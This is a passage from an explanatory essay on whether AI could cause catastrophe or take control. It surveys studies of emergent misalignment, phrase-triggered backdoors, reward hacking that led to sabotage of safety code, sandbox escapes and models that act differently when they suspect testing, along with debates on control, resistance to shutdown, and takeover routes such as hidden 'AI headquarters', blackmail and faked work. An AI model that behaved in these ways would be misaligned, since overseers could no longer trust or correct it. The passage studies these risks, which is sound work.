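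Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. So the flawed code was probably not enough by itself to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general about what sort of assistant would secretly give people bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, instead interprets the result as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

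Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have thought the model was safe.

The damage can be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that resembled a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. Betley's team had used 6,000 examples to cause the damage, so protection seems to have taken less training than harm here, contrary to premise 1. The comparison is rough, because Betley's team was not trying to find the smallest amount of training that would do harm. Developers also have to notice the damage before they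 can repair it, which would be difficult in the version with the hidden phrase.

A model can learn to misbehave broadly even if nobody chooses harmful examples for its training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but its other misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

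These experiments weaken the idea that a developer has to specify every human value separately, because models readily pick up a general character from narrow examples. That makes it easier to train a good character, but it also lets a mistake in one part of training affect everything else.

### Is control impossible in principle?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no program can reliably keep a superintelligent AI from doing harm. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

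No program can always tell whether another program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so a perfect harm checker would reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can determine this in every case.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must be right about *every* program. Similarly, no program can identify all software that will crash, but engineers have proved important facts about particular programs. For example, the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires.

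A less ambitious checker could answer "safe" only when it has a proof, and "don't know" otherwise. It would reject many harmless systems, but it would never approve a harmful one if the proof covered every kind of harm that mattered. Developers could then choose a system they can check and refuse to run the rest. The theorem doesn't favor attackers, because a hostile AI system also could not determine, for every possible defensive program, whether it would stop an attack.

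The practical difficulty of proving a model safe is much more serious than the theorem. A modern AI model contains billions or trillions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and nobody has a precise definition of harm to use in a proof. Engineers might prove that a computer running the model has no internet connection, but it would be much harder to prove that the model will never persuade an employee to connect it.

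Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify what a system smarter than they are will do, and that every form of control has a flaw. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a highway. A car with better judgment would wait for a safe place, and one designed to improve the passenger's health might drive to a gym. The passenger loses control as the car relies more on its own judgment.

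This is a trade-off people can live with. Most passengers would happily give up the power to stop on a highway, as long as they could still choose where to go and get out when they arrived. Controlling a system also doesn't require predicting everything it does. A weak chess player cannot predict a chess program's moves, but can be sure that it will not move a rook diagonally, because its programmers ruled that out. But an AI system with internet access can take vastly more actions, and nobody has yet written rules that exclude all the dangerous ones.

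### Could safety measures make the eventual disaster worse?

Some philosophers worry about what happens if safety measures work, but not perfectly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for some chalk, which will help her get higher but will not prevent the fall. Giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that AI is in a similar position:

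1. AI safety will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion counterintuitive and present the argument as a puzzle, but they think the argument is hard to answer. Making disasters rarer doesn't help by itself, because a rarer disaster will on average come later, when AI is more powerful.

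The reply they call Optimism is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. It also demands ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes exceed safety by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the result would be. The point about precision restates the claim that breaking is easier than building, and it has the same weakness, because a hostile system would also need precision to take over.

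Mitigation means accepting that failures will happen and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm can be harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but smoothing them out is almost impossible. They allow that some measures could both prevent a failure and reduce its harm, like handles attached to the rock face. One such measure for AI is limiting which computers a system can reach, which makes a failure both less likely and less damaging.

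Holism is the reply that the whole course of events matters, not just the first failure. People might learn from a failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still clearly the right thing to do. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the case of AI is less clear, because a small early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

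The argument depends heavily on developers making AI more powerful indefinitely. If they eventually stop, a large enough improvement in safety reduces the expected damage, even though a smaller one can increase it. Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each more powerful than the last, and then stop making it more powerful. Each generation has the same chance of failing, and a failure in generation k does k units of damage and ends the project. If the chance is 50%, the expected damage is about 2.0 units. Reducing the chance to 10% raises the expected damage to 3.0, as the argument predicts. But reducing it to 1% lowers the expected damage to 0.5, because there is now a 90% chance that all ten generations are safe.

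If developers keep building more capable AI systems indefinitely, any fixed chance of failure per generation will eventually lead to a failure, so the chance would have to keep falling. If it started at 10% and halved with each generation, the chance of ever having a failure would be about 19%. Nobody has shown that developers can keep up that rate of improvement, and if the damage from a failure doubled with each generation, even that rate would not be enough to reduce the expected damage.

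The third premise is also true only of some safety measures. Alignment resembles the chalk if, as Nielsen argued, it attracts money that speeds up dangerous technology. But a rule that forbids a company to train a more powerful system until it has solved a safety problem slows development. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer measures that slow AI development or limit the damage, rather than to give up on safety.

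### Newer models behave better, but they suspect tests

There is some evidence that developers are reducing the chance of failure. Anthropic tests whether its models try to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 did so less often. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2 was barely better than that model.

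Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures of alignment, and that the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models did better still. So at least among one company's recent models, the more capable ones have not behaved worse in tests. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he thinks such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes", even though the company collects a lot of data.

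The main reason for doubt is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that this had become more common and could hide dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. The company also looked for signs of such suspicion inside Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer cheema, notes that suspicion appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

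A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much suspicion changes the behavior of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British safety test, Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

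The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 could be almost entirely real or not real at all, depending on how often the newer model suspected it was being tested, which nobody has published. Suppose, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it suspects a test, so that all the misconduct in the 3.1% of scenarios came from cases where it didn't suspect one. If it was suspicious in 43% of scenarios, its misconduct rate in the rest would be 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If it was suspicious in 96% of them, the rate would be 3.1% / 0.04, or about 78%, and it could be worse than Mythos 5. These percentages come from different tests, so neither result estimates how Mythos 5.2 really behaves.

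Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal signals that go with suspicion and repeating the test. Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misconduct in some cases. Better tests would help, but developers also need to catch misconduct during real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK institute, reports that many properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

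## Could well-behaved AI systems hold off hostile ones?

Developers may not have to make every AI system safe if the safe ones can stop the others. Yann LeCun makes this argument in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. Asked what would happen if a person gave an AI system the goal of dominating others, he answers that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with people. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he called the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous".

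Police usually win because the state has far more people, money and weapons than any criminal. Well-behaved AI systems could have a similar advantage, which would probably be enough to win a long struggle for money or computing power. That advantage would help much less against an attack that a hostile system could finish before the others reacted. LeCun's reply also depends on somebody knowing how to build well-behaved systems that are about as capable as the hostile ones.

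### Matching the attacker's strategy

The most careful version of this reply is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%, and asks whether people can expect to keep at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They can if, for every strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that works about as well. People could then divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each would do about as well as the AI does. The influence has to be flexible, like money, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

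The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, and no actual theft is needed. If an unaligned AI works out that building chip factories is the best way to gain influence, an equally capable aligned AI can work that out too and earn the profits for its own owners. The unaligned AI therefore gains nothing by keeping its plans secret.

Jessica Taylor proved the mathematical result behind this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player in such a game chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows the other players' strategy.

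The proof splits the friendly players into teams the same size as the hostile one. If 10 players out of 100 are hostile, the other 90 can form nine teams of ten. Each team chooses its actions in the same way as the hostile team, making its own random choices if the strategy involves chance. All ten teams are then in the same position, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and the friendly teams together can expect 90%. The friendly teams don't need to coordinate any better than the hostile team does.

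A large majority is important here because a smaller one can lose even in a symmetric game, as a reader of Taylor's post pointed out. For example, five players start with $2 each and secretly choose red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays $1 to each player in the smaller group. If two players agree to choose different colors, they always finish with at least $5 of the $10, so the other three, who are 60% of the players, can't get more than half of the money.

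The theorem has two more serious problems when applied to AI. It guarantees only an average, so if the winner takes everything, 99% of the influence could mean a 1% chance of losing all of it. It also assumes a fixed total, so no player can destroy anything, which leaves out the possibility that makes the asymmetry between harm and protection dangerous.

### Strategies that people cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI systems but can't make them pursue human aims, then building one is a good strategy for gaining influence, but only the unaligned side can use that strategy.

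A modest handicap would matter much less. If safeguards made aligned systems half as effective for the same computing power, an advantage of 99 to 1 would shrink only to 49.5 to 1. Slower growth among aligned systems would be more dangerous because the effect accumulates. If the hostile side doubled its resources every six months while everyone else took a year, it would grow from 1% of the total to half in less than seven years, unless somebody stopped it.

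People are also easier to kill than software. An AI system could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and people could not make the same threat in return, because the AI does not eat or breathe. Christiano adds that AI is vulnerable too, since it depends on complex infrastructure. He isn't sure which side this favors.

An attacker might be able to win by persuasion, without killing anyone. An aligned AI takes its aims from a person, so whoever changes that person's mind also changes what the AI does. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strictly controlled conditions, but few would accept living that way. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests giving people AI systems that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation.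 The attacker then has to persuade a person helped by a slightly weaker AI, which is harder than persuading the person alone. Buterin thinks it might be enough at first to protect the politicians, officials and company staff who make the key decisions.

Threats can let a small minority demand far more than its share. In Christiano's example, 1% of the powerful agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this, because it would be threatening to destroy what it already has. If the minority would carry out its threat with probability q, the majority keeps 99 × (1 − q) percent on average by refusing, and 50% by giving in. Refusing is better as long as q is below about 49%. If the threat came from an AI system that didn't mind the world ending, q could be higher than that. Even then, the majority might be wise to refuse, because giving in would encourage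 the next threat.

Someone who doesn't care whether the world survives can also use profitable technologies that are too risky for anyone else. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. His argument doesn't cover people who would cause it on purpose, and when Wei Dai raised that case in the comments, Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. This is probably the worst case for the strategy-stealing assumption, because people can match every strategy for gaining influence and still fail to stop someone who only wants to destroy.

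Most people also want things other than power, and have scruples about how they gain it. If people spent only a tenth of their resources on influencing the long-run future, an AI with 1% of all resources could gain nearly 10% of the influence by spending everything on it. Christiano expects this to be a one-time gain that a majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savings. He thinks strong scruples are a bigger problem, and would probably break the assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who lacked them.

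### Can a majority simply stop a minority?

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true, but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were and then examine the ways it fails. The website where the essay appeared let readers assign a probability to this conclusion. Of the 23 who did, 18 gave it less than 50%, and the median was 28%. These readers chose to vote, so the figures are not a survey of experts.

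Christiano's simpler reason for hope is that, in practice, a majority can just stop a minority from doing something bad, without having to match its strategy. Governments arrest counterfeiters rather than printing fake money of their own. People with 99% of the world's resources could likewise shut down a hostile system's computers, freeze its accounts and guard the laboratories it might try to use.

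They would have to know which systems were hostile, though. An AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to attack would seem to belong to the 99%. If such systems controlled a tenth of the supposedly aligned resources, the hostile share would be about 11% instead of 1%. It could be far higher if most of the world used copies of a few models. One reader of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, argued that AI systems are much more alike than people are, so if developers fail to align one, the others may turn out misaligned for the same reason. Another reader replied that different companies' systems would still have different values, which is a reason not to rely on a single company for defense.

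The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's essay, thought people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting each other. But he was a little confused about how the world would get into that position. He usually worries about cases where developers deploy their systems without having solved alignment, and the unaligned AI ends up with most of the resources. He could imagine Christiano's case arising if developers had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice.

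### Defenders who wait for permission

A perfectly obedient AI system could still lose to a hostile one because of its obedience. Wei Dai argued in the comments on Christiano's essay that an AI that respects people's wishes will also respect their mistakes, which unaligned systems can exploit. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may realize that the program is getting into better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another program choose every move.

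Christiano replied that people need not give such narrow orders. Someone could tell an AI to gain flexible influence on their behalf and make sure that they stay in control of it. The AI could then plan as well as an unaligned one, and the person would decide later how to use the influence.

Dai wasn't convinced, because the AI would have to judge what its user would want after careful thought. It might conclude that the user would want it to keep running, and resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people might want to insist on a working off switch even if they would not prefer one on reflection.

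There is a trade-off between keeping control of AI systems and keeping up with a rival, but it is less severe for tasks where people can easily undo what the system does. An AI system can safely disconnect a computer that seems to be under attack without asking anyone, because a person can reconnect it an hour later. Letting it launch missiles without asking would be far more dangerous, because no one could undo the damage.

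The law slows defenders down too. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and deceive people into helping it. A company that suspects another company's AI system of planning an attack can't legally break in and shut it down. It has to persuade the owner or go to the police, who may find that the servers are in another country or that the system hasn't yet broken any law.

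But obeying the law brings large advantages. Defenders can buy computing power and hire staff openly, and cloud companies will usually cooperate with them, while a hostile system loses its hacked servers as soon as the owners notice. Governments can also change the law in an emergency. Barak points to the harsh restrictions they quickly imposed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Legal limits therefore probably delay the defenders' response more than they weaken it in the end, so they are most dangerous if an attack takes hours or days instead of months.

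### Does losing in one field mean losing everything?

A hostile system might win by being better in a single field, such as biology, if an advantage there were enough for a takeover. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether any field offers such an advantage and how hard it would be to gain.

Suppose there are five such fields, each with three independent layers of protection, and each layer misses one attack in five. An attack in one field then gets through 0.8% of the time, and an attacker that tries all five has about a 3.9% chance of succeeding at least once. This part of the worry is correct, because every additional field adds to the danger.

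Defenders could reduce the risk to about 0.8% by adding a fourth layer of the same quality in each of the five fields. They could get the same result with a single layer that protects all five, such as a monitoring program that catches four out of five hostile AI systems before they attack.

Barak gives another reason to favor detection. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from an AI model has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection with every request. Most plans for a takeover would also involve several steps in different fields. An AI system that wanted to release a pathogen might have to escape from its developer's computers, get money, deceive a laboratory and stay hidden until the release. Defenders would need to block only one of these steps to stop the plan.

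If a shared layer fails, every field is exposed at once. If the monitoring program were a copy of the hostile system, or the hostile system could reliably fool it, the risk would return to 3.9%. Defenders would therefore want a monitoring program built by a different developer, and would still need protections within each field.

### When the dangerous ability arrives first

Defenders can have better AI than attackers and still be too late. In a simple hypothetical, AI systems improve by one level a year, and a level 10 system can destroy civilization but only a level 13 system can work out how to protect it. Careful developers are one level ahead of hostile users, and installing the protection takes a year. Hostile users would then be able to destroy civilization three years before the protection was in place.

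The careful developers reach level 10 in year 0, and the hostile users reach it in year 1. The developers reach level 13 in year 3 and finish installing the protection in year 4. Civilization is therefore exposed for three years, even though the developers have the better AI the whole time.

More generally, the number of years of exposure is

(G − B)/r + T

where G is the gap between the dangerous level and the protective one, B is the number of levels by which hostile users are behind, r is the number of levels gained per year, and T is the number of years needed to install the protection. In the example this is (3 − 1)/1 + 1 = 3. If hostile users were five levels behind instead of one, the result would be −1, meaning that the protection would be ready a year before anyone could attack.

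The effect of speeding up AI depends on whether the defenders' lead is larger than the gap. If the lead is one level, doubling the rate of progress shortens the exposure from three years to two. If the lead is five levels, the same doubling uses up the spare year, and any faster progress leaves civilization exposed. Slowing down clearly helps when the lead is five levels, because it gives people more time to install protections they already know how to make. When the lead is one level, slowing down prolongs the exposure unless people use the extra time to build protections that don't require advanced AI, such as better ventilation.

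If the most advanced AI system is itself misaligned, the defenders have no lead, so B is zero and the exposure in the example is four years.

Nobody knows how large G is. It could be negative in some fields, meaning that protection takes less capable AI than destruction does. Defenders might also make up for having less capable AI by using much more of it, but this has limits. One of Barak's readers pointed out that people in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid headed for Earth, no matter how much they spent.

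Barak expects that as long as aligned superintelligent systems dominate unaligned ones, they will discover any dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. Developers can help by giving defenders their best models before anyone else. Anthropic can do this with Mythos 5.2 because organizations have to apply for access. But if open-weight models are only about three months behind, as Sebastian Raschka calculated for December 2026, defenders' head start would be much shorter than the year that installation takes in the example.

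The same reader doubted that defenders would win the race every time. Superintelligent AI might produce a century of technological progress in five years, and each dangerous invention would be another chance for defenders to fail. If there were ten such inventions and defenders had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, they would have a 40% chance of failing at least once.

### Is it safer to have many powerful AI systems or few?

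Even if developers solved alignment, their AI systems might obey whoever owned them. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that this could end in disaster. He expects a growing number of people to control AI systems that can improve themselves. One owner could tell a system to hide, build robot factories, improve itself and then take over. Herd thinks the first owner to try this would probably win, and would tend to be one of the worst people, because better people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

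If each owner had a 1% chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9% a year with nine owners and 63% with 100. Herd notes that people have survived the nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. He thinks people might survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, but not indefinitely, unless those systems found ways to cooperate that nobody has thought of.

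According to Herd, Steven Byrnes reached similar conclusions in a 2022 essay about defending the world against out-of-control AI. Byrnes focused on misaligned AI systems that attack early, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, and especially on attacks that set off a full nuclear war. Herd thinks this is less likely than his own scenario, because he expects AI systems to follow instructions and the first groups that control them to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Better alignment would help to prevent the attacks Byrnes describes, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, but Herd's scenario needs a different remedy because the AI system is aligned and a person orders the attack.

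Herd also quotes another writer, Eli Tyre, on the conditions under which somebody would have to act first to prevent disaster. The decisive way of fighting would have to favor either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and be possible to develop cheaply or in secret. Tyre thinks these conditions are very reasonable to expect, because attackers would look for a method that met them. Still, an underground robot factory needs machines, power and materials, and a government watching for these might notice.

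One reader objected that if the first attack wins, a protective first move should work too. Careful people with the first powerful system could use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Herd agreed this was possible but worried that these people would wait too long. After the discussion, he thought it likely that the first groups would try it, even if it was risky. He hoped they would act together, by declaring a moratorium and sharing the benefits of AI with other countries.

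Buterin draws almost the opposite lesson in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, the leading AI secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

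Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease as contagious as measles, in which one case might lead to 15 others in a population without immunity, would then cause fewer than one new infection per case and die out. These are rough guesses, and he doesn't claim that people would escape unharmed. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI system that already has a lot of power to lose.

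His defenses would work only if the hostile AI did not control local security forces, could not disable everyone's computers at once, and had not persuaded people that they didn't need to protect themselves. He therefore wants several groups to have advanced AI, and thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one of them gets very far ahead. A reader in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, doubted that people would build such defenses in time. The reader said that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in protection.

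Barak's view is closer to Buterin's. He argues that how much damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, his example, has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He adds that the defenders' advantage would have to be overwhelming, like the United States' advantage over North Korea rather than its advantage over Russia.

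The example of North Korea is better evidence about takeover than about harm. North Korea can't rule the world, but it could kill millions of people, and far stronger countries have failed to disarm it. Its leaders also want to stay alive, which may not be true of everyone who controls a powerful AI system.

Buterin's advice is right for a hostile system that has to outgrow its rivals before it can win, because several strong rivals can notice and resist it. Herd's worry applies to attacks that are easy to launch and irreversible, because each additional owner of a powerful system might launch one. Since both kinds of attack may be possible, the safest arrangement is probably a few independent developers or governments close enough in ability to check each other. Everyone else could still use AI for defense, such as programs that find and fix flaws in their own software, without having the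 most dangerous systems.

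## Does the power to do harm bring the power to take control?

A country can have enough weapons to kill millions of people and still govern nobody outside its borders. An AI system could likewise be able to do enormous damage but unable to run the world afterwards. Premise 4 is that harm, or the threat of it, moves control from people to AI. The asymmetry between attack and defense does little to support this premise and partly counts against it, because a ruler has to build things and protect them, which is harder than destroying them.

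AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs. The most advanced chips come from a few factories with thousands of suppliers, and people still do most of the physical work. An attack that killed most of those people would also cut off the attacker's supplies. If a tenth of an AI system's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel and crews.

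An AI system that seeks lasting power therefore has things to defend, and under premise 1 they are harder to defend than to attack. People could burn down a substation far more easily than an AI could guard every substation it relied on. If the AI needed ten supplies, such as power, cooling water and spare parts, and each had an independent 90% chance of surviving the collapse of society, the chance that all ten would survive is only about 35%.

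An AI system could improve those odds by preparing. One hidden data center with its own generators and a warehouse of spare parts might last for years, while people would have to go on feeding billions. But the system would eventually need mines and factories, and either people or robots to work in them. This is a problem only if it has a long-term aim that requires it to survive its own attack.

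### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, studied whether AI could cause the most extreme kind of harm, human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then tried to disprove this by examining three threats. It considered only whether an AI system could cause extinction, leaving aside whether one would try.

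Nuclear war was the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although a very deadly disease would not be enough to cause extinction by itself. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI system would have to find another way to reach them.

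Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make every year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get the gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

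An AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or nuclear launch systems;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed.

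Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that somebody could plausibly build an AI system that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the team started out doubting that any such scenario existed and ended with two that it could not rule out. The requirements also tend to be met together, since a system that can deceive people for years is probably good at many other things.

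The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It complained that RAND had considered only three methods, when a system much smarter than RAND's researchers might find others. Its better objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI system was in control, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed.

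Rotterdam shows that taking control can require very little killing. But the German army was already in the country and threatening to bomb other cities, and Dutch officials and workers afterwards kept the trains and power stations running under occupation. A bomber fleet without an army could have done the same damage but would not have been able to govern anyone. As one reader of the reply pointed out, RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction, so the study cannot settle how hard taking control would be.

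### How harm could still lead to control

An attacker can avoid destroying its own supplies by making threats it hopes never to carry out. A criminal who locks a hospital's files wants the hospital to stay open and pay. An AI system with a hidden stock of pathogens might demand computing power or legal protection while people went on running the grid. A minority that makes such threats can demand far more than its share if people believe it would rather see everyone lose than back down.

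An AI system that still needs human workers would lose them if it killed everybody, so people might reasonably doubt a threat to do so. A threat against one city would be easier to believe. Ruling also takes a long series of demands. If people gave in to each one with 95% probability, an AI system that made 20 demands would have only about a 36% chance of never being refused. After a refusal, it would have to either do some of the damage it had threatened or show that it was bluffing, and meanwhile people would be looking for the weapon.

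An attacker might also take control by disabling the few people who could organize a response, roughly as in a military coup. The plotters seize the president, the broadcasters and the army's headquarters, and most civil servants go to work the next morning as usual. An AI system could perhaps cut off a government's communications and send false orders in its name, but these would work only until people noticed. To enforce its orders as coup plotters do with soldiers, the system would need human allies or armed robots.

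In a crisis, people may hand over authority themselves. After a fire in the German parliament building in February 1933, the government suspended civil liberties within a day, and within a month the parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The crisis helped Hitler because he was already chancellor. An AI system could benefit from a disaster in the same way only if people already trusted it, for example because it ran the cyber defenses they now needed.

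An AI system given emergency powers in a disaster could have helped cause it. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, and even then nobody knew the agents' motives. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A real government that gave emergency powers to an AI system during such a week might be giving them to a system working with the attackers. The government could reduce this danger by setting a time limit on those powers and keeping people trained to run the affected systems by hand.

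An AI could solve the problem of supplies most completely by replacing human labor before doing any harm. In the scenario in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a secretly hostile group of AI systems gains control of all the leading AI companies' models and gives the companies the technical advances they ask for. It then persuades one company to let it build helpful robots. Many people support automating the economy because it is profitable and impressive. According to the essay, automating the economy is harder than killing humanity afterward.

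This seems right, and it makes the danger depend on something people can observe. To be independent of people, an AI system would need machines that could mine materials, run chip factories and repair one another. Robots that assemble cars would not be enough if people still made the robots' motors and chips. Building all that would probably take years, and governments could track how much of it worked without people. But they might see nothing wrong, because an economy automated by loyal AI systems would look the same.

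### Karnofsky's case that AI could win by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems with humanlike skills in research and planning have begun to coordinate against humanity. He thinks they could win even if they were no smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers such as Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that could invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone.

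His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

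or about 300 million years. If the training took one year, the same computers could afterwards run about 300 million copies at once. That is more than 100 times as many people as serve in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the same chips, so their number might soon reach billions.

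People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a place they controlled where nobody could easily shut them down. They might pay or blackmail people to rent buildings and computers for them, so that the headquarters officially belonged to humans. They might also stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

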